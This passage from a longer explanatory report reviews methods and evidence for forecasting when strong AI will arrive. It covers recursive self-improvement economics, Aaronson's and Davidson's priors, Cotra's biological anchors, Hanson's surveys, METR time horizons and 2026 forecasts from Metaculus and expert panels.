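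Agents did much worse without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The researchers gave agents the central questions of two good, unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then judged what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the agents failed at the part that matters most if finding strong AI takes new ideas.

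Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Improving on a researcher's wrong turn is a much easier test than choosing a good research question. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, went further and argued that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control.

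### When research speeds itself up

If better AI does make research faster, faster research should produce still better AI. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a model from growth economics.

Let A be software efficiency. If A doubles, a company needs half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. Let R be research effort, which combines the work of people, AI agents and the computers that run experiments. In a simple version of the model,

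growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β.

The number λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder each further improvement is than the last. The return to research is

r = λ / β.

If effort grows by a steady percentage each year, efficiency eventually grows by r times that percentage. But if effort stays constant, the growth of A slows, because A keeps rising in the denominator. Economists have found this pattern in industries from farming to computer chips, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

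AI adds a loop, because more efficient software also does more of the research. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in A raises research effort by s percent, so that R = A^s. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^(β(rs − 1)).

With the number of people and chips fixed, growth speeds up if r × s is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

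- If r × s = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. The next three take about 17, 24 and 34 months. AI is helping with the research, but the improvements get harder faster than the help grows.
- If r × s = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The times add up to only 41 months even for infinitely many doublings. No real program can become infinitely efficient, so something would have to stop the process before then.

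### Has AI passed the threshold?

To estimate where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues needed both r and s. They took r to be 1, because efficiency had been roughly tripling each year while the research staff and chips had been roughly tripling too. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. On past evidence, a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. If each point raises research effort by a fraction x, then s = 6.5x, and the condition is

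1 × 6.5 × x > 1, or x > 0.15.

So progress would accelerate by itself if a model one point better made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9 percent, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. This gives r × s ≈ 0.6. In the example above, each doubling would then take about a third longer than the one before. Real progress doesn't have to slow down this way, because companies keep adding chips and people.

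The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, other technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic report, warns that such surveys are hard to calibrate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 says that AI has significantly sped up the company's research but that the company doesn't yet believe the speed has doubled. Even a doubling over 16 points would come to only 4.4 percent a point.

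The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent a point. The 9 percent estimate would exceed that threshold, but the 4.4 percent estimate would not. These estimates are also averages over more than a year, and later models may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

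A burst of progress wouldn't settle the matter either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointed out in May 2026 that the jump in ability with Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat. An acceleration could also run into a bottleneck. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's computing to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and the gains would then stop until someone improved the other step. Experiments may be such a bottleneck, since even a thousand tireless researchers need chips to test their ideas.

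Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities than in broad ones. AI may become very good at making training cheaper and raising test scores, because a computer can check both. It may remain much worse at finding a method for learning efficiently in a new environment, which today's systems lack and strong AI would need. But they say an agent working on the narrow goals might come across such a method.

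## From estimates of difficulty to arrival dates

To get a date for strong AI, a forecaster divides the work that remains by the rate at which people get through it:

T = W / r.

In 1950 Turing divided 3,000 person-years of work among sixty programmers and got fifty years. A builder estimates how long a house will take in the same way, and usually knows both the amount of work and the rate of progress to within a factor of two. With strong AI, people don't agree on what to count as the work. If it consists of six missing insights, which is roughly Carmack's view, and researchers find one every two years, it will take twelve years. If it consists of Aaronson's million little keys and researchers find a thousand a year, it will take a thousand years.

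The rate can also grow. If research output rises steadily by a fraction g each year, the wait becomes

T = ln(1 + g × W/r) / g,

where W/r is the time the work would take at today's rate. A thousand years of work at today's rate then takes 93 years if output grows by 4 percent a year, and 43 years if it grows by 11 percent. So a person can think the job is enormous and still expect someone to finish it within a century. The formula assumes that the last discoveries are no harder than the first, which is often false, and the model of self-accelerating research needed a separate term for that.

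### When the work is uncertain by factors of ten

Aaronson's answer in 2009 suggested a log-uniform distribution, in which each factor of ten is equally likely. If the wait lies somewhere between a and b years, the chance that strong AI arrives within x years is

log(x/a) / log(b/a).

For a range of 10 to 10,000 years, the chance of arrival within 20 years is log 2 / log 1,000, or 10 percent. The table compares this with the results of other ways of representing ignorance about the arrival date.

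| Distribution of the wait | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10 to 10,000 years | 10% | 33% | 316 years |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 10,000 years | 33% | 50% | 100 years |
| Log-uniform, 10 to 100,000 years | 8% | 25% | 1,000 years |
| Every year up to 10,000 equally likely | 0.2% | 1% | 5,000 years |

The average wait in the first row is about 1,400 years, but someone with those beliefs would also think there was a one in ten chance of strong AI within twenty years. A homeowner who faced a one in ten chance of a fire over twenty years would buy insurance, so knowing very little about when strong AI will arrive is no reason to plan as if it were far away.

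The last row implies a strong opinion about how hard the problem is, even though it treats all years alike and may look the most neutral. It gives a 90 percent chance that the wait is longer than a thousand years, and a person who has no idea of the difficulty shouldn't be that confident.

The log-uniform distribution is also partly arbitrary. Lowering its bottom end from ten years to one triples the chance of arrival within twenty years, and someone who knows nothing about when strong AI will arrive has no basis for choosing a bottom end. The distribution also doesn't explain why many people now expect strong AI soon. Someone who started with the second row in 2009 and learned only that seventeen years had passed without strong AI would now give about a 12 percent chance of it in the next twenty. Much higher forecasts have to be based on what AI systems have done since 2009.

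### What Aaronson concluded

In December 2023, after people on Twitter had mocked his part in the 2009 conversation, Aaronson wrote that he had been wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might start to transform civilization within a decade or so. He said he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, and not on those who predicted there would be none. He concluded that nobody should use radical ignorance as an excuse for assuming that everything will stay much the same.

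Aaronson also wrote in his own defense that Yudkowsky had not foreseen what happened either. Yudkowsky seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but progress came from making neural networks bigger. Hardly anyone had predicted the results. Kurzweil had, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson found it hard to believe he had a sound method. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that should have led him to predict the results, since researchers still couldn't predict which abilities would appear at which size. Once he saw the evidence, during the pandemic, he changed his mind and took a job at OpenAI.

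Most of this defence is fair. In 2009 both men thought that computing power was not the main obstacle, and that shared assumption held up worse than any of the claims they disputed. But Yudkowsky's range of one to ten decades did not depend on being right about the method and, unlike Aaronson's estimate, it allowed for surprises in the near future.

Aaronson's best evidence against his own view is an idea he remembered having in 2014, that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this, and supposed they had a good reason he didn't know. The idea, which can be stated in one sentence, worked a few years later.

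In the comments, Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, recalled that the theory of 2010 had suggested such progress was impossible with any foreseeable method. Radically new methods might have taken a hundred or a thousand years to develop. He concluded that his field had overestimated both how well it understood learning and how complex human intelligence is.

### Asking researchers how far they have come

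In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson tried to measure the rate of progress directly. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI and guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If 5 percent takes 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years, of which 380 remain. At 10 percent, 180 years remain.

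Over the next five years he asked experts in other subfields the same question. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for reasoning by analogy. Aaron Dollar said less than 1 percent for robotic grasping, which implies a wait of more than 1,980 years, though Dollar had seen progress speed up. Claire Cardie said 20 percent for natural language processing, and Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level twenty years earlier.

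AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* used the answers Hanson collected to estimate a median wait of 372 years from 2020. The same method gave a median of 36 years for a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Experience explains part of this tenfold gap. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with that much experience implied a wait of 142 years, while the answers of those with less than ten years implied 24.

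A likely reason is that progress was speeding up, as 67 percent of the 2016 respondents thought. Someone who joined the field in 1996 averages in many slow years that someone who joined in 2012 never saw. If a field has covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years, it needs another 380 years at a constant rate, but only about 21 if its rate has been doubling every five years and continues to do so. In that case it covers 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units in the first 20 years, which makes the whole distance 300 units.

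Assuming progress at a constant rate, Cardie's answer put human-level language processing in the 2090s. Within about ten years of 2013, language models could do most of what researchers had meant by the term that year. Dollar's answer has held up better so far, since robots still can't match human hands in ordinary houses. A more basic weakness of the method is that "five percent of the distance" has no unit, so an expert who gives that answer is reporting how hard the remaining work feels, which is what Yudkowsky accused Aaronson of doing.

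In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He also doubted that progress would be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

### Counting failed attempts

In 2021, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagined a person who had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort the world was putting into AI and that strong AI hadn't arrived. He asked how likely that person should think it was to arrive by a given year. He started with Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year as a trial that either produces strong AI or fails. After N failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(N + 2) chance of success. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave strong AI a 1/66 chance of arriving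 in 2021 and a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten years. He also objects to the as-long-again rule that Yudkowsky had used in 2009. A building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because we know how long buildings last.

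Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a number m that reflects how hard the goal looked before anyone started. The chance of success within the next k trials is then

k / (N + m − 1 + k).

He chose m by looking at other ambitious goals. Scientists had often achieved remarkable things within a few decades, such as going from no knowledge of the strong nuclear force in 1930 to an atomic bomb in 1945, so he wanted at least a 5 percent chance of success in the first fifty years. That means m can be at most about 1,000. He counted only two developments that had transformed work and society as strong AI would, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and concluded that m should be at least 100. He settled on about 300, for which the formula gives 16 / (64 + 299 + 16), or a 4 percent chance by 2036.

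He next adjusted for growth in research effort. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4 percent a year, so he counted each 4 percent of growth as one trial. His preferred source put growth in AI researchers at 11 percent a year, or 2.75 trials a year. Sixteen years then contain 44 trials instead of 16. If the past 64 years are counted at the same rate, they contain 176 failed trials, and the chance by 2036 is 44 / (176 + 299 + 44), or about 8 percent. Counting trials by growth in computing power raised the chance to 15 percent. His overall estimate was 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

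In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson justifies the choice of percentages by citing deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude of the effort required. Aaronson had the same uncertainty in 2009, but Davidson lets effort grow exponentially, so each tenfold increase in difficulty adds a limited number of years.

Davidson's most useful result is that the long record of failure ("they have been promising this since the 1950s") does not by itself justify a probability much below 5 percent for strong AI by 2036. With this method, a person in 1956 would have given strong AI even odds of arriving within m years. Someone who set m at 3,000, in the spirit of Aaronson's guess, would give strong AI a 0.5 percent chance by 2036, but nearly all of that pessimism comes from the starting assumption and very little from the 64 failures.

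Davidson's method leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. He says so, and doesn't offer 8 percent as his full opinion. In 2021 that omission was a reason to treat the estimate with caution. By 2026, someone with only the information this method uses would have missed almost all the evidence about the date.

### Counting computation

Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take, with the methods of that year, to train an AI that could transform the economy. She based her estimates on biology. The lowest used the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest was the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the estimates in between, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and varied how long it had to act before it got feedback on its performance. She weighted the estimates, then forecast when someone could afford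 that much compute. Epoch AI describes this approach as treating compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

Let C be the effective compute of the largest training run so far, which counts both the hardware and the efficiency of the methods. If it grows by a factor G every year, the wait is

log(W/C) / log G.

A factor of ten in difficulty therefore adds a fixed number of years. With G = 3.6, roughly the growth Cotra expected, it adds 1.8 years. If strong AI needed a million times more computing than she thought, it would arrive about eleven years later, provided growth continued at that rate. For Aaronson, by contrast, a factor of ten in difficulty had turned hundreds of years into thousands.

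*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gave about a 46 percent chance that the necessary computing would be available by 2050. Cotra's own median date was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, examines why that date now looks too late. Cotra had forecast spending and chip prices fairly well, but effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Hardware contributed a factor of 3.6 and better methods a factor of 3.0.

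Her largest mistake was underestimating how quickly methods would improve. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She guessed that progress on a transformative AI would be slower, and settled on about 30 percent a year. The real figure was about 200 percent. Over six years, methods become 5 times as efficient at 30 percent a year and about 730 times as efficient at 200 percent. She had written that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

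GPT-3 had used about 10²³ FLOP, and Astral Codex Ten puts strong AI about twelve orders of magnitude above that. At growth of 3.6 times a year, closing the gap takes 22 years, so strong AI would arrive around 2042. (Cotra's own date was later because she expected spending growth to slow.) At 10.7 times a year, it takes under 12 years, and the date is about 2032. Davidson's more elaborate 2023 version of the model gives 2030 with the corrected numbers.

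Yudkowsky had attacked this approach in 2021, in an imaginary conversation that begins with Hans Moravec. Moravec predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, because he expected computers to match the brain's 10 trillion operations a second by then. Computers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate available computing power from a graph, but he knew almost nothing about how much a mind would take at a given level of knowledge. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips run billions of steps a second, so Yudkowsky thought that a builder who understood intelligence well could need far less computing than a brain uses. He also thought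 that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would find better ones first.

Moravec's failure is a strong argument against predicting a date from hardware alone, but Cotra's method has held up better than Yudkowsky expected. No new paradigm has replaced the training of large neural networks, and steady growth in computing has kept producing better systems. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless credits Yudkowsky with good reasons for expecting strong AI before 2050. The corrected model's date of 2030 is weaker support than it seems, because the biological estimates of W are still guesses. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, the model would have looked just as accurate up to now.

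The model's range of likely dates was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10 percent chance that strong AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model used a single known number for the rate of progress in methods. If Cotra had used a wide range instead, the model would have allowed for much earlier dates.

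Cotra moved her median arrival date to 2040 in August 2022, with a 15 percent chance by 2030. Her main reason was that she no longer thought the AI had to do nearly all scientific work. She had come to think that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March she thought her software forecasts for the year were much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

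### Does the size of the program predict the date?

The people whose views of the program appear in earlier sections also gave dates or ruled some out. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. According to Thubron's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*, Carmack said in 2023 that "something really big and important" would be publicly visible in six to eight years. Richard Sutton, who had just joined Carmack's company, described the 2030 target more modestly, as a prototype that showed signs of life. Chollet said in 2025 that he had shortened his estimate from ten years to about five.

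| Who, and when | Length of the code | What people still had to find | Date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | about 5 million lines | a machine that can learn like a child | about 2000 | 50 years |
| Aaronson, 2009 | no figure | a million little keys | a few thousand years away | thousands of years |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 1 million lines | how the brain works, from better scans | 2029 | 19 years |
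| Allen, 2011 | no figure | a scientific understanding of the mind | after 2045 | over 34 years |
| Carmack, 2023 | tens of thousands of lines | fewer than six insights | about 2030 | 6 to 8 years |
| Chollet, 2025 | under 10,000 lines | a way to find short programs efficiently | about 2030 | 5 years |

Estimated program length does not predict the estimated arrival date. Kurzweil's program is at least a hundred times as long as Chollet's, yet their dates are about a year apart. Turing estimated the longest program and gave the earliest date, while the two people with the latest dates gave no length. There are too few cases to calculate a meaningful correlation, but there is a reason not to expect one. By Boehm's formula, a company could write Kurzweil's million lines in about five years, so the whole range of lengths in the table can shift a date by only a few years.

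How much each person thought was left to discover is a better guide to the date they predicted. Carmack thought researchers lacked a few ideas and expected a short wait, whereas Allen thought they lacked a science and Aaronson thought they lacked more discoveries than anyone could list. When each person made their prediction also matters. Carmack and Chollet gave their dates after ChatGPT, when there was far more progress to extrapolate from.

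Kurzweil settled early on a date that now looks reasonable, mainly by extending curves of computing power. The AI researcher Peter Norvig commented on Aaronson's 2023 post that some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to rest on little more than those curves. But Norvig was inclined to trust Kurzweil's predictions more because Kurzweil had a better record than he did. Moravec extended much the same curves and was wrong by at least sixteen years, which is a reason not to trust the method too much.

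### Forecasts in 2026

Many current forecasts start from measurements by METR. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then finds the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. This is the system's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. In that data the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If the trend continues, the wait for any longer task is

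doubling time × log₂(target length / present length).

After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated how long it would take AI to do tasks that take a person a month, with 80 percent reliability. GPT-5 managed that reliability on tasks of about 25 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 400 times as long, or 8.6 doublings, which would take four years at 170 days per doubling. The UK's AI Security Institute has since estimated 4.2 months per doubling at 80 percent reliability, which would shorten the wait to three years. The date depends mostly on the doubling time. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the measured horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, but a change of that size moves the date by only about a month.

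METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and in May 2026 it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its present tasks. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, a system would reach year-long tasks in the middle of 2028, but nobody can currently check whether the trend is still holding. The tasks are also mostly well-defined software work that a program can score. A system that completes half of them would fail at many jobs where mistakes have serious consequences or where nobody has written down what success means.

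The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses these horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In its first update of 2026, the group reported that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new measurements. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says its dates have since moved slightly earlier.

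Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, asks when two levels of general AI will arrive. On 26 July 2026 its users' median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a fully general one, which among other things must direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition, an AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

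| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI that a company would keep over all its programmers | mid-2028 or slightly earlier |
| Metaculus users | weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | first general AI | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | better than 90% of professionals in non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts | the same | 2050, if before 2100 |

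The experts' median estimate of 2050 assumes that strong AI arrives this century, which they gave an 80 percent chance. Very roughly, this means a 40 percent chance by 2050. The institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, because recent benchmark results were higher than the panel expected.

### What forecasters still disagree about

None of these forecasts depends on how many lines of code strong AI needs or on doubt about whether a suitable program exists. Metaculus and the experts differ by almost twenty years because they disagree about other aspects of the difficulty.

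One of these is whether long jobs can be divided into short ones. Astral Codex Ten argues that hardly any human work requires a horizon of years, since people can divide most projects into pieces that take less than a year, and employees leave and hand their work to others. On that view, a system that can work alone for a few weeks or months is nearly good enough, and a few more doublings of the time horizon will produce one. But an employee who takes over a project has usually spent years learning a trade, and today's systems don't learn that way while they work. If learning on the job requires a new idea, the trend in time horizons may continue for years without leading to strong AI.

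Forecasters also differ over how long the present rate can last. Spending on chips can't multiply every year forever, so a forecast based on growth in computing has most of its probability in the years before that growth slows. Cotra's 2022 forecast, for example, put the probability of arrival at nearly 4 percent a year in the late 2030s and only 1 percent a year in the 2040s. AI that speeds up AI research could make up for the slowdown, but the feedback between better AI and faster research so far seems too weak to sustain an acceleration.

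Some of the gap may be caution, which the record partly supports. Turing, Moravec and Lenat expected too much too soon, while Aaronson, Hanson's veterans and Cotra expected progress to be slower than it was. The forecasts that were too late are more recent and came from people who had watched the field closely, so forecasters now have better reason to worry about being too late than too early. This applies mainly to work that a computer can do by itself. Strong AI in the full sense would also have to do physical work, such as repairing a leaking sink. The institute's panel set that requirement aside and Metaculus tests it only with a model car, so strong AI in this sense could arrive later than any date in the table.
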